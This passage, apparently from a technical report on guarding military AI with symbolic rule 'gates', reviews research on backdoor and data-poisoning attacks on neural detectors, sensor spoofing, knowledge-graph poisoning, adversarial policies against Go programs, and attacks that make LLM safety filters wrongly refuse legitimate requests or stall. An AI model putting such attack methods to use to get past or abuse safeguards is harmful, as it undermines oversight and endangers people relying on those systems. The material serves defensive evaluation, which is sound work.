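Supervision becomes harder as scenes become more complicated. According to Marconato and colleagues, supervision prevented all shortcuts in several tests with digits and simple shapes but not in a test with real driving images. In the worst case, developers would have to label every possible combination of facts, and 20 yes-or-no facts have over a million combinations. A large AI model could do the labelling, but such models sometimes get even basic concepts wrong.

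Developers can also look for shortcuts before and after training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces them to symmetries in the rules and studies when a set of rules allows only the intended meanings. In the driving example, "pedestrian" and "red light" play the same role, so swapping them does not change the rule's result. Adding a rule that a light cannot be red and green at once can break the symmetry if the training images include green lights. After training, developers can compare several networks that all give the right answers. If the networks disagree about the facts, at least one has learned a shortcut. Agreement is weaker evidence, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

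### Backdoors in the detectors

A network can learn false symbols by accident, or an enemy can teach it them through a backdoor. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* tested such backdoors in four tasks. Two were the addition and driving tasks discussed above, where the results depended heavily on which facts the attacker controlled. The other two were multiplying a handwritten digit by a known number, and recognising an item of clothing in an image, given a second item as trusted data. In the clothing task, the rules required the two items to suit the same season and be worn on different parts of the body.

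The study used four kinds of trigger: a small patch, a slight warping of the image, a change to its frequency content and a faint reflection. This table gives further results for the patch, as the percentage of originally correct answers that the attack changed to the attacker's target or, in the last four rows, to anything wrong:

| Task | Attacker's aim | Network alone | With logic |
|---|---|---|---|
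| Multiplication | "0" | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Clothing | "Bag" | 99.9 | 81.6 |
| Clothing | "Ankle boot" | 99.9 | 56.7 |
| Driving | "Stop" | 97.9 | 98.4 |
| Addition | Any wrong answer | 98.4 | 92.6 |
| Multiplication | Any wrong answer | 79.8 | 51.6 |
| Clothing | Any wrong answer | 99.7 | 78.3 |
| Driving | Any wrong answer | 94.6 | 95.7 |

The protection depended on the logic of the task, as the reachability limits predict. In the multiplication task with the logic, the patch produced the target 0 almost every time, but no trigger produced 13. Without the logic, the reflection trigger produced 13 in 89.4 per cent of cases. A bag was a much easier target than an ankle boot because it goes with nine of the ten kinds of second item.

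Logic gave little protection in the addition task when the attacker would accept any wrong answer. The poisoned training data raised each total by one, and the network could reproduce this by reading each marked digit as one higher than it was. Reading a 5 as a 6 turned 5 + 8 into 14, which is correct arithmetic on a false fact. This rarely works for multiplication. Raising the answer to 5 × 8 by one gives 41, which no misreading of the 5 can produce, since reading it as a 6 gives 48. With the warping trigger, the attack's success rate in the multiplication task fell from 83.3 per cent without the logic to 0.6 per cent with it.

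The network learned the trigger even where the logic blocked the attack. When the researchers plotted the network's internal representations, the marked images formed a separate group after an attacker had poisoned just 1 per cent of the training data. This group appeared earlier than in the network without logic. The rules therefore left the backdoor in place and only kept it from producing the attacker's chosen answer. The attack might start to work if engineers reused the detector with different rules or relaxed the rules for a new mission.

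The best protection in these tests came from a fact the attacker could not change. When the target was "T-shirt", the patch succeeded in at least 99.7 per cent of cases where the second item was compatible with a T-shirt, and in none of the others. The attacker could poison images and final answers but not the second item or the labels for the intermediate facts. The study suggests that an attacker who could poison those labels might bypass the logic by teaching the network false but consistent facts. Supervising the intermediate symbols helps against shortcuts, but it also gives an enemy a new set of labels to corrupt, so a defender has to control who produces them.

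### Independent sensors

On the battlefield, a fact that the attacker can't alter usually has to come from a different sensor. A radar speed or a thermal image can contradict a picture that an enemy has altered. The second sensor helps only if it fails independently of the first.

*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) proposes a form of this protection that compares the messages cars broadcast with what their sensors observe. The paper cites evidence that this check works against false satellite-navigation signals, as long as the radar and the LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, remain accurate. The check fails against an attacker who can falsify those sensors too. The paper recommends either sensors that an enemy would have to attack in different ways or hardware that proves nobody has tampered with a sensor's output.

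A single attack can sometimes fool different types of sensor at once. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a 3D-printed object that misled both a car's camera and its LiDAR, and evaded every detector in the test that combined the two. Both sensors respond to an object's shape, so one shape can deceive both. The survey also describes a timing attack in which delaying genuine LiDAR data by a single frame cut a standard measure of detection accuracy by 88.5 per cent.

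An attacker can also forge each sensor's evidence separately and make the forgeries match. Khan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, added a false object to the camera image and a matching cluster of points to the LiDAR data. In 400 street scenes, this deceived the perception model 85.5 per cent of the time. Khan inserted the false data in software, without building the infrared projector and laser equipment a real attack would need. The experiment therefore shows that agreement between sensors is weak evidence once an attacker controls both, but it does not show how easily an attacker could gain that control.

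The effect of an attack also depends on how the system weighs its sensors. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that a combined system was very sensitive to attacks on the camera and much less sensitive to the radar attacks it tested. A system that relies mostly on its camera gains little from having a radar. The paper proposes estimating each sensor's reliability separately and checking whether the sensors agree, but it did not test that design. Similarly, in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), an expert from RUSI, a British defence think tank, explains that the effect of the striped paint on Russian lorries depends partly on how the enemy combines ordinary and thermal cameras.

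Armies have long tried to fool several sensors at once. Finabel (2025), a European organisation for cooperation between armies, advises that a decoy must reproduce the real equipment's visual, thermal, electromagnetic and radar signatures. Fiorenza (2023) reported for Janes that the Czech company Inflatech was supplying Ukraine with inflatable Leopard 2A4 tanks. Kyiv Post describes Inflatech decoys that drive on small tracked platforms and contain metallic fibres to imitate heat and radar signatures.

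A decoy like this is hard for a gate to catch because the detectors may be working properly. The vehicle really does have a warm, turret-shaped object on it. Making the sensors tamper-proof would not help, since nobody has tampered with them. The rules need to test for something the decoy does not imitate well. Inflatech gives its Leopard decoy an optical "granularity" of 0.2 metres, a thermal one of 0.6 metres and an electronic one of 4 metres. If a smaller number means finer detail, radar may be the best way to expose it. The decoy also weighs only 44 kilograms, so it should not leave the deep ruts of a real tank. A rule about ruts would be harder for the decoy to satisfy than another rule about appearance, though it would be useless on a paved road.

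Enemies can feed false facts to human listeners too. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) recalls making a fake radio call from a command post in Pokrovsk in January 2025, knowing that Russian forces were listening. An intercepted call might look like independent confirmation of what a drone has seen, but if the same enemy staged both the call and what the drone saw, they count as one source.

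### Tampering with stored knowledge

Stored records do not depend on the camera, but an enemy may be able to influence what goes into them. Xi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, studied this in knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between pairs of things. A military example might be:

⟨building 12, is used as, school⟩

They tested systems that answered questions about cyber threats, medicine and general knowledge. Such systems often draw on public sources, so an attacker may get false facts into them without breaking into a computer. An attacker can also plant misleading evidence that changes the question an analyst asks. For instance, the maker of a malicious program can add behaviour that makes it resemble another.

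The attacks worked well in all three areas. For questions about medical treatment, the attacker's chosen answer was among the system's top five in 10 per cent of cases before the attack. False facts alone raised this to 86 per cent, and adding misleading evidence raised it to 97 per cent. For questions about software vulnerabilities, the figures were 5, 55 and 71 per cent. Answers to unrelated questions barely changed, so routine checks might not reveal the attack. The attack came close to its full effect with 50 to 100 false facts, in graphs of 93,000 to 5.6 million facts.

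These numbers do not apply directly to a symbolic gate. The systems used neural networks to place related things near each other in a mathematical space and then chose the answers closest to the question, so a false fact could influence answers that did not logically depend on it. A gate that looks up exact records is affected only by the records its rules read. But one false record about whether a building is a school could be enough to defeat it.

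Xi and colleagues tried to filter out false facts by deleting those that fitted worst with the rest of the graph. Deleting 30 per cent of the facts weakened the attacks, but the top five answers then included a correct one for 72 per cent of ordinary vulnerability questions, down from 100 per cent. Unusual facts are often true, and they may be the most important ones in war.

Digital signatures can protect a whole rule base with the kind of check that SecureClaw makes on an approved tool call. The person who approves the rules signs them with a secret key, and the gate uses the matching public key to confirm that nobody has changed them since. This protection fails if an attacker obtains the secret key or alters the program that does the checking.

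A signature shows who approved a record and that it has not changed, but not that it is true. Xi and colleagues did not test signatures, and the false facts in their attack could enter a graph before anyone signed it. The outdated record of the Iranian school would also have passed a signature check. Records therefore also need to be audited, and each needs a named source, a date of last confirmation and an expiry date after which the gate treats the fact as unknown. For the most dangerous outputs, an auditor can use reachability, the measure from the backdoor study, to work out which facts an enemy would have to forge. If a single public record can clear a building for attack, the rule should require a second source.

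### Refusing to decide without the facts

An enemy who cannot forge a fact may still be able to hide it, which disables any rule that lets unknown facts pass. The remedy is to give each fact three possible values, true, false and unknown, and to pass an output only when every required fact is true:

| Turret detector | Gate's response to the label "tank" |
|---|---|
| Turret present | Pass |
| Turret absent | Block |
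| Cannot tell | Refer to a human |

Xi and colleagues provide some evidence that refusing to answer can block attacks but also lose correct answers. They removed a quarter of the illnesses from their medical graph and asked about treatments for the missing ones. The system guessed from similar illnesses instead of refusing, and false facts raised the share of its top-five lists containing the attacker's chosen treatment from 8 to 69 per cent. Refusing would have prevented those answers. But without an attack, the guesses included a correct treatment 70 per cent of the time, and refusing would have lost those too.

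The gate also needs to treat uncertain facts as unknown, commonly by setting a threshold such as a probability of 90 per cent. This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, so that facts with a probability of 90 per cent are true about nine times in ten. Richards and colleagues measured calibration by grouping answers by confidence and comparing each group's confidence with its accuracy. In the task of counting 3s and 4s in five images, the average gap was slightly smaller with the Scallop program (1.4 to 1.7 percentage points) than without it (2.1). However, the largest gap in any group was much larger with Scallop (65 to 68 points) than without it (32).

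Those figures come from clean images and describe final answers, but they show that even when the average is good, a threshold can mean very little within some range of confidence. An attack can make this worse by making a detector confidently wrong. If an altered image leads the detector to assign a probability of 99 per cent to a non-existent turret, no fact is missing, so nothing causes the gate to refuse.

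## Harmful decisions that break no rule, and blocks an enemy can provoke

A gate can fail even when every fact it reads is true. It passes any harmful decision that no rule forbids. An enemy may also gain by getting the gate to block decisions that the force needs to make.

### An armoured force sent to the wrong places

In a StarCraft II study from Purdue University and the US Army Research Laboratory, Dabholkar and colleagues showed how much damage permitted orders can do. They tested planners in two scenarios. In TigerClaw, which Army experts developed at a course for captains, a Blue armoured force must cross a dry riverbed with only two usable crossing points and defeat a Red force defending the far side. In the other, Blue defends against a Red attack on a map of the area around Fort Irwin, California. Blue has tanks, mechanised infantry, mortars, scouts and aviation, and Red follows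 a script.

The planner can order each group only to hold or to attack one of nine areas of the map. Troops move only under an attack order, which sends the group towards the area and makes it fire on any enemy within range along the way. An action mask removes orders that are invalid in the game.

The attack altered the map image and the list of numbers describing the units. Dabholkar and colleagues left the mask unchanged because they could think of no realistic setting in which an attacker would alter it. In most cases, the planner's median score fell steeply at budgets (ε) as small as 0.05. Dabholkar and colleagues judged ε = 0.1 the best compromise between damage and concealment. Over 100 simulated TigerClaw battles at that budget, Blue lost more units than usual and Red lost fewer. Blue's aviation, which was critical to winning, finished with 2 per cent of its health, while Red's finished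 with 77 per cent. In the defensive scenario, Blue retreated towards the bottom of the map instead of pursuing Red. Blue's health fell only slightly, but far more of the Red force survived.

The mask worked correctly throughout and allowed every misdirected order, though the paper does not stress this. At three moments in one battle, the adversarial attack changed the planner's most likely order from attacking one area to attacking another, from attacking to holding, and from holding to attacking. Any of these orders could be sensible at some point in a battle. Nobody designed the mask as a defence, and it contained no rules about which valid orders were unwise, so this is not evidence that gating fails.

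One planner, trained on TigerClaw with the A3C algorithm, barely reacted to the attack, even at budgets above 0.1, but it also scored much lower than the others without an attack. To find out whether A3C was the reason, Dabholkar and colleagues trained another planner with PPO, the algorithm behind their best results, and stopped early, when its score was similarly low. That planner resisted the attack too. The researchers then tried 10,000 random changes to a single observation, and both weak planners nearly always produced almost the same output. The attack had little effect on them because their output depended little on what they observed. A gate that forbade nearly every order would look robust for the same reason, so a test should report the score under attack as well as the drop in score.

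### A rule that might have caught the orders

Many of the misdirected orders in TigerClaw sent Blue to areas with no Red troops. An obvious extra rule is therefore "no attack on an area with no reported enemy":

attack(g, a) → there is an enemy e such that in(e, a) ∧ age(e) < 10 minutes

Here g is a Blue group, a is an area, and age(e) is the time since the last report of enemy e. The ten-minute limit is invented.

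The rule needs the positions of Red's units and the age of each report, from a source the attack does not reach. Dabholkar and colleagues found that changing only the map image did about as much damage as changing both inputs, whereas small changes to the list alone did little. The list also contains unit positions, so a gate that read them from there would have had correct positions during an attack on the image. An attacker who knew about the gate would forge the list as well, so reports that arrive over a separate link would be safer.

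Even with perfect information, the rule against attacking where no enemy is reported would forbid many sound manoeuvres. Since attacking is the only way to move, Blue could not cross the riverbed to an empty bank, send scouts to look for the enemy, go round a flank or withdraw a damaged group. A lack of reports may also mean only that nobody has looked. A designer could exempt scouts and allow moves into neighbouring areas, but each exemption gives the attacker more orders to exploit. For example, Blue's troops often moved back and forth around one position during adversarial attacks, and the exemption for neighbouring areas would allow this.

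The rule would also miss some of the bad orders. Of the three orders that became common under attack, one was a hold, which the rule does not cover. Another was an attack on the centre of the map, which Blue also ordered often early in a normal battle, when it was destroying most of the Red force.

The number of orders that a rule removes is a poor measure of its value. Let Q(s, a) be the score Blue can expect after giving order a in situation s, let a\* be the best order, and let A(s) be the orders the gate permits. The most an attacker can cost Blue at that step without breaking a rule is

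worst permitted loss = max over a in A(s) of [Q(s, a\*) − Q(s, a)]

Suppose Red troops occupy three of the nine areas, and the expected scores for Blue's aviation are these invented numbers:

| Order | Expected score | Does the rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack exposed artillery | 60 | Yes |
| Attack infantry | 40 | Yes |
| Hold | 20 | Yes |
| Attack any of the six empty areas | −10 | No |
| Attack Red's strongest position | −50 | Yes |

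The rule removes six of the ten orders, but the worst permitted loss is still 110 because the most harmful order, an attack on a real enemy, is allowed. The adversarial attack in the study pushed the planner away from its preferred order without selecting a replacement, so the rule might have reduced the damage. An attacker who selected the replacement could avoid the rule completely.

Some harmful behaviour, such as moving troops back and forth, appears only in a sequence of orders. A rule could prevent this by limiting how often a group reverses direction within a certain time. The gate could check this against its own log of past orders, which an attacker cannot change by altering the planner's observations. But the rule would also stop a group from reversing repeatedly to dodge artillery fire.

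### Opponents who alter no input

An enemy may not need to tamper with the data. The best evidence comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. These programs could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training they could run KataGo's network on any position and see its output, but not its weights.

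The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a hard-coded rule, in effect an action gate, that forbade KataGo from passing until its only legal moves were inside territory it had already secured. With the rule in place, the attacker lost all 1,000 games. The rule weakened normal play only slightly. KataGo with the rule won 456 of 1,000 games against KataGo without it when neither looked ahead, and 461 of 1,000 when both did.

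Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the version with the rule. This one lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo did not look ahead, and 95.7 per cent when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. The attacker played badly enough to lose to amateurs. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which can take over an hour.

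KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. A gate that referred only uncertain decisions to a human would probably have passed the decisive mistakes.

The ring attack also worked, though less often, on programs it had not practised against, winning 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of games against two of them without retraining. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from game records and used it to win more than 90 per cent of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

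### Attempts to repair the Go programs

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a later version. After further training, the attacker won 47 per cent of games using a slightly different form of the same attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One was KataGo's own continued training on attack positions. Another was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other. The third replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. This table gives the results for new attackers that used forms of the ring attack:

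| Defence | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, reports that the attacker that won 65 per cent against the December 2023 version won only 27 per cent when KataGo examined 65,536 positions. Another attacker won 81 per cent of games against the program from the nine-round contest when it examined 512 positions, but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. In the nine-round contest, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defender.

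None of these three defences was a symbolic gate. People can easily teach a beginner to avoid the ring attack, so a written rule against it may be possible. The rule would have to recognise a ring in danger early enough to save it, which is harder than checking whether a player may pass. Wang and colleagues could write the rule against passing only after they had seen the exploit, which also shows the limits of this approach.

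The weakness still seems to exist. In August 2026, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people could beat the best programs by playing deliberately chaotic moves, even after giving the program nine stones (三言财经, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His claim is weaker evidence than a series of recorded games. In ordinary play, humans still need a head start. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 by playing cautiously with a two-stone head start (观察者网, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026).

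KataGo has since released networks that use transformers. The analysis service AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports stronger analysis and fewer mistakes in complicated fights. The ring attack may still work, since Tseng and colleagues' transformer was stronger than most human players and still lost to it.

### When a rule removes the right move

Tseng and colleagues found another attack, which used Go's superko rule against KataGo. The rule forbids any move that would repeat an earlier board position. The attacker set up a position in which KataGo needlessly gave up two stones and then needed to capture one back, but the rule forbade the capture. This "gift" attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. KataGo had trained under the rule, and its network received a list of the moves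 that the rule forbade.

An enemy who knows a gate's rules could create a situation in which the gate forbids the response the force needs. Sometimes the block is right. If an enemy parks a missile launcher beside a hospital, a rule against strikes near hospitals should still apply, even though the enemy benefits. In other cases the block is mistaken, such as when an enemy makes a real threat look like a civilian vehicle.

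Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, measured how much damage an attacker can do by removing legal actions. The approximate loss from leaving an agent only one action in a given situation is

loss ≈ ρ · [Q(s, a\*) − Q(s, a_forced)]

where ρ is how often the situation arises and a_forced is the action that remains. An attacker therefore does most harm by removing good actions in common situations where the alternatives are much worse. In a simplified form of poker with 5,531 possible situations for the victim, the agent lost an average of 0.09 points per hand normally, 0.63 when actions disappeared at random, and 3.00 when a trained attacker chose which to remove. The targeted attack thus did about 4.8 times the damage of the random one. In a separate comparison that restricted the same number of situations each way, the ratio was about 2.2.

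In a pursuit game on a small grid, the fleeing agent scored 0.70 normally and 0.71 when it could never move up, because it learned to go around. When an attacker chose which move to remove in each position, the score fell to −0.58. Planners can likewise learn to work around a permanent restriction such as a no-fly zone, but blocks that an enemy triggers at the worst moment are harder to plan around.

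The attacker in Kujur's study directly controlled the list of legal actions. A real enemy could provoke only the blocks that the gate's rules and sensors made possible, so the figures indicate which blocks would do the most harm but not how often an enemy could provoke them.

### Easier to provoke than to bypass

A gate that requires several facts is harder to bypass but easier to trigger. Suppose again that an enemy has an independent 30 per cent chance of falsifying each of three facts, whether by making a lorry appear to have a tank's tracks, turret or gun, or by hiding one of these on a real tank. The results depend on how many of the three the gate requires before it accepts the label "tank":

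| Features required | Chance that a disguised lorry passes | Chance that the gate blocks a disguised tank |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 2.7% | 65.7% |
| Any two | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| Any one | 65.7% | 2.7% |

Changing the requirement reduces one weakness but worsens the other. Adding two more detectors and requiring any three of the five features would reduce both chances to about 16 per cent. Making each fact harder to falsify would help much more. If the enemy's chance of falsifying each fact fell from 30 to 10 per cent, both chances under the two-of-three rule would fall to 2.8 per cent. In practice, hiding a turret under a net may be easier than imitating one, so even under the two-of-three rule, an enemy could find it easier to provoke a block than to bypass the rule.

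Experiments with language models show that attackers can exploit cautious systems in this way. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) used adversarial text and tampered training data to make safety filters reject legitimate requests, and recommended testing filters for false alarms as well as missed attacks. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) found that injected safety phrases could make robots stop or call a human. None of the rules the researchers put in the robots' prompts reliably distinguished these phrases from real hazard warnings. *From Shield to Target* (2026) showed that attackers can also stall a system with text that makes a learned filter reason for much longer, which delays every action that needs the filter's approval.

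These were attacks on learned systems, but a symbolic gate that stops whenever anyone reports a hazard would have the same weakness. The robot study suggests defences outside the language model, such as checking the speaker's voice or using hardware interlocks. The equivalent for a military gate would be to verify who sent a report before letting it stop an action.

### Choosing the fallback action

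Holding is a common fallback action, but it may be what the enemy wants. In TigerClaw, the adversarial attack sometimes changed an order to attack into an order to hold. If Blue had used a gate that defaulted to a hold whenever it blocked an order, an enemy could have achieved the same result by provoking a block.

A predictable fallback can also help the enemy. Suppose a blocked unit can hold or withdraw, and the enemy has time to prepare for only one of these. With invented figures, a unit that holds loses 10 if the enemy has prepared for that and 2 otherwise, while a unit that withdraws loses 6 if the enemy has prepared for that and 2 otherwise. An enemy who knows the fallback can make the unit lose 10 if it always holds or 6 if it always withdraws. If the unit holds at random one time in three and otherwise withdraws, it loses about 4.7 on average, whichever the enemy prepares for. The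 rules must allow both options, and nearby friendly units must be able to cope with either.

A gate can also change the proposed action as little as possible instead of blocking it. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) describes a filter for drones that assumes any sensor may be giving false readings. It compares past readings and commands to work out where the drone could plausibly be, then chooses a safe command close to the original. In tests on a real drone, this prevented unsafe behaviour during a sensor attack. The method suits flight much better than the choice of a target, because a slightly gentler turn is usually still useful.

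### Thresholds and alarm fatigue

A designer can set a blocking threshold by comparing costs. If acting on a wrong output costs c_w and blocking a right one costs c_b, blocking has the lower expected cost when

P(wrong) > c_b / (c_b + c_w)

If a mistaken strike is 50 times as bad as a missed opportunity, the gate should block when the chance of error is above about 2 per cent. An enemy could then stop a sound strike by raising the gate's estimate of that chance from 1 to 3 per cent. For a defence against incoming missiles, failing to fire might be 50 times as bad as firing by mistake, which would put the threshold at about 98 per cent. The same increase would then have no effect. The threshold should therefore vary with the kind of decision. The harm assigned to a false block should also include what an enemy could do while the system waits.

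Referring blocked outputs to people gives an enemy another target. In the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles, the gate blocked about 640 outputs, and 58 of those blocks, about one in 11, caught real errors. If an enemy provoked another 1,000 false blocks, the operators would have two and a half times as many cases to review, and only about one in 28 would be a real error.

According to the robot study, repeated false alerts would teach operators to ignore real ones, the "cry-wolf" effect. The study did not test this on people, so it does not show how many false alerts operators would tolerate or how quickly they would stop checking. Both probably depend on how long each review takes and what else the operators have to do. An experiment would need to give trained operators realistic workloads and measure how often they missed real errors as false alerts increased.

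A sudden rise in blocks could be a sign of an attack, so a gate should record how often each rule triggers. Operators are likely to loosen a rule that causes too many false alarms, and an enemy might provoke those alarms deliberately to get a real deception past the gate later.

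## What has been tested on military tasks

The most direct test of symbolic gating would have a learned system do a military task, a gate check its outputs, and an adaptive attack target both. A search focused on papers published since June 2025 found no such test. The published studies each lack at least one of these features, most often the adaptive attack. Armed forces may have run classified tests, but outsiders cannot judge them.

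### DARPA's ANSR programme

The Pentagon's research agency DARPA launched the Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) programme in 2022 to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. According to DARPA's *ANSR* web page, a trustworthy system must be robust to "domain-informed and adversarial perturbations", behave predictably, and come with evidence about its safety and risks.

DARPA's call for proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), describes a reconnaissance task in a crowded city. A soldier marks an area of interest, and an autonomous system such as a drone explores it without further help. The system must tell enemies from civilians, work out what they are doing, and map threats and safe routes. It would also carry an "effects payload", a military term that can cover weapons, but a human would control its use.

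DARPA wanted ANSR to combine the network and the symbolic part more closely than a separate gate does, with each adjusting to the other until they reach an answer that fits both. It argued that run-time monitoring and recovery can keep a system safe but may trigger the fallback so often that the mission fails. A success in ANSR would support neurosymbolic systems in general, but it would not show that a gate around an ordinary network works.

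DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) names eight organisations to develop the algorithms, including the University of California, Los Angeles, Carnegie Mellon University, SRI International and Vanderbilt University. Four of the eight would also develop ways to show that the systems are safe. Another company, Systems & Technology Research, would build the demonstrations, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory would test the results.

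Having a separate evaluator is a strength, and DARPA wanted it to act as a red team, a group that plays the enemy. But the numerical target for robustness was a performance loss of less than 5 per cent when testers varied a scene, for example by changing the types of objects in it or how they moved. A system could meet this target and still fail under an adaptive attack. Two of the three experiments planned for the first phase also assumed perfect perception, so they could not test the effect of false facts.

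The original schedule put the live exercises between October 2025 and January 2027. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* lists budgets totalling about $47 million for 2023 to 2026, and takes a sharp fall in the last year as a sign that the programme was probably near completion. Searches in late 2026 found no published evaluation results, but they did not cover news reports of the live exercises. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (DARPA)* describes TrinityNS, a framework that combines large AI models with logic programming, but gives no test figures. Vanderbilt University's project page, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, acknowledges that the claimed advantages of neurosymbolic AI "have not been substantiated in convincing, scaled examples".

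### Finding errors in images of military vehicles

The closest published work to a consistency gate on military images comes from Arizona State University, with funding from the US Army Research Office. Kricheli, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge*, assembled 9,444 images of military vehicles. A neural network gave each vehicle a broad label, such as "tank", and a specific one, such as "T-72". The researchers then learned rules for spotting wrong labels, in this form:

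error_tank(x) ← assign_tank(x) ∧ (cond₁(x) ∨ cond₂(x) ∨ …)

The rule flags the label "tank" as an error if any listed condition is true. One condition might be that the same network gives the image the specific label "BM-30", a rocket launcher. Other conditions come from a second network that labels the same image, or from networks that each recognise a single class.

A program chose the conditions for each label by maximising the F1 score for detecting errors:

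F1 = 2c / (f + e)

Here c is the number of errors the rule catches, f the number of labels it flags, and e the total number of errors. Suppose the network labels 100 vehicles "tank" and 30 of those labels are wrong. A rule that flags 35 of them and catches 25 errors scores 50/65, or 0.77. Adding a condition that catches three more errors but flags ten correct labels lowers the score to 56/78, or 0.72, so the program would leave it out. The score treats false blocks and missed errors as equally bad, though a commander might weigh them differently.

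The next table compares the new rules with an earlier rule-learning method and a neural network trained to detect errors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of errors caught and the share of correct outputs passed.

| Error detector | Balanced accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| Earlier rule-learning method | 83.5% | 82.6% |
| New rules | 84.1% | 83.2% |

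The rules did better than the neural detector, but improved on the earlier rules by less than one percentage point. The specific label was wrong in about 740 of the 1,621 test images. If a gate with a balanced accuracy of 84 per cent caught 84 per cent of those errors and passed 84 per cent of the correct labels, it would still let through about 118 wrong labels and block about 141 correct ones.

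Much of the detection probably came from the additional networks. The main network's broad and specific labels contradicted each other in only 126 images, so a rule that looked only for those contradictions could catch at most 17 per cent of the errors. In the remaining errors, the two labels were consistent with each other, as when the network mistook one kind of tank for another. The rules needed the additional networks to find these errors, but those networks had learned from the same training data as the main network and received the same image, so they could all fail together.

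Kricheli and colleagues studied natural errors and did not test adversarial attacks. When they replaced some vehicle classes in the training labels with wrong ones, error detection declined gradually. This shows some tolerance of incomplete knowledge but does not show resistance to attack.

The hierarchy behind the rules can also be wrong, and a gate would enforce the mistake every time. The hierarchy used here counts the D-30 as self-propelled artillery, although the standard D-30 is a towed howitzer.

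The researchers also retrained the main network using the learned rules, and its accuracy rose from 54.4 to 62.4 per cent for specific labels and from 77.2 to 82.2 per cent for broad ones. Contradictory pairs of labels fell from 126 to 87, and a gate that applied the hierarchy at run time could have stopped the remaining 87.

### Recognising aircraft by their attributes

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has tested neurosymbolic learning for geospatial intelligence, the analysis of images and maps for military or security purposes. In *NeuroSymbolic Approaches as a Vector for Assured Artificial Intelligence*, Ly, Richards and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary networks with systems that identify an aircraft from its attributes. They used ISED (Infer-Sample-Estimate-Descend), which, unlike Scallop, can train a network with a program that provides no gradients, so developers can use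 a wider range of programs.

The rules slightly reduced accuracy on both sets of aircraft images:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | With symbolic program | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RarePlanes | 92.1% | 89.7% | 30% |
| MTARSI | 92.5% | 91.1% | 19% |

In return, an analyst can trace a wrong answer to the attribute that the network misread, such as wing shape, which could help after a suspected deception. Ly and colleagues also built software that turns written descriptions of aircraft into a table of attributes and a matching model. This would save work when new aircraft appear, but an error in a description could carry over into the rules.

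The study's summary reports accuracy on ordinary inputs but no test under attack. Its program computes the answer from the attributes, so it is not a gate. The design resembles that of the leaf-recognition task, where Richards and colleagues found that adding a program made attacks more successful. Whether the same would happen with aircraft is unknown, but better explanations are not evidence that a system is harder to attack.

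### Cyber-defence agents and changing opponents

Vanderbilt researchers have tested neurosymbolic agents in a simulated computer network against opponents that change their behaviour. They used the second of the CAGE challenges, a series of public exercises that *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes. The network has 13 machines, including office computers, business servers and one critical server that keeps operations running. An attacker starts with access to an office computer and tries to reach and disrupt the critical server. The defender can inspect machines, set up decoys, remove malicious software or restore a machine to a safe state.

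In *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2024) organised the defender as a behaviour tree, a program that works through a fixed structure of conditions and actions at every step. The tree first checks whether the attacker has changed strategy, then selects a type of defence and carries it out. Neural networks recognise the strategy and choose the defensive action. The tree makes the agent's decisions easier to follow, but it has no rules that check whether a chosen action is safe, so this version has no symbolic gate.

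The agent faced three scripted attackers. One explored the network machine by machine, another used full knowledge of the network to go straight to the critical server, and the third explored first and then switched to the direct route. The simulation deducted points for each machine the attacker held and many more for disrupting the critical server, so a score closer to zero is better.

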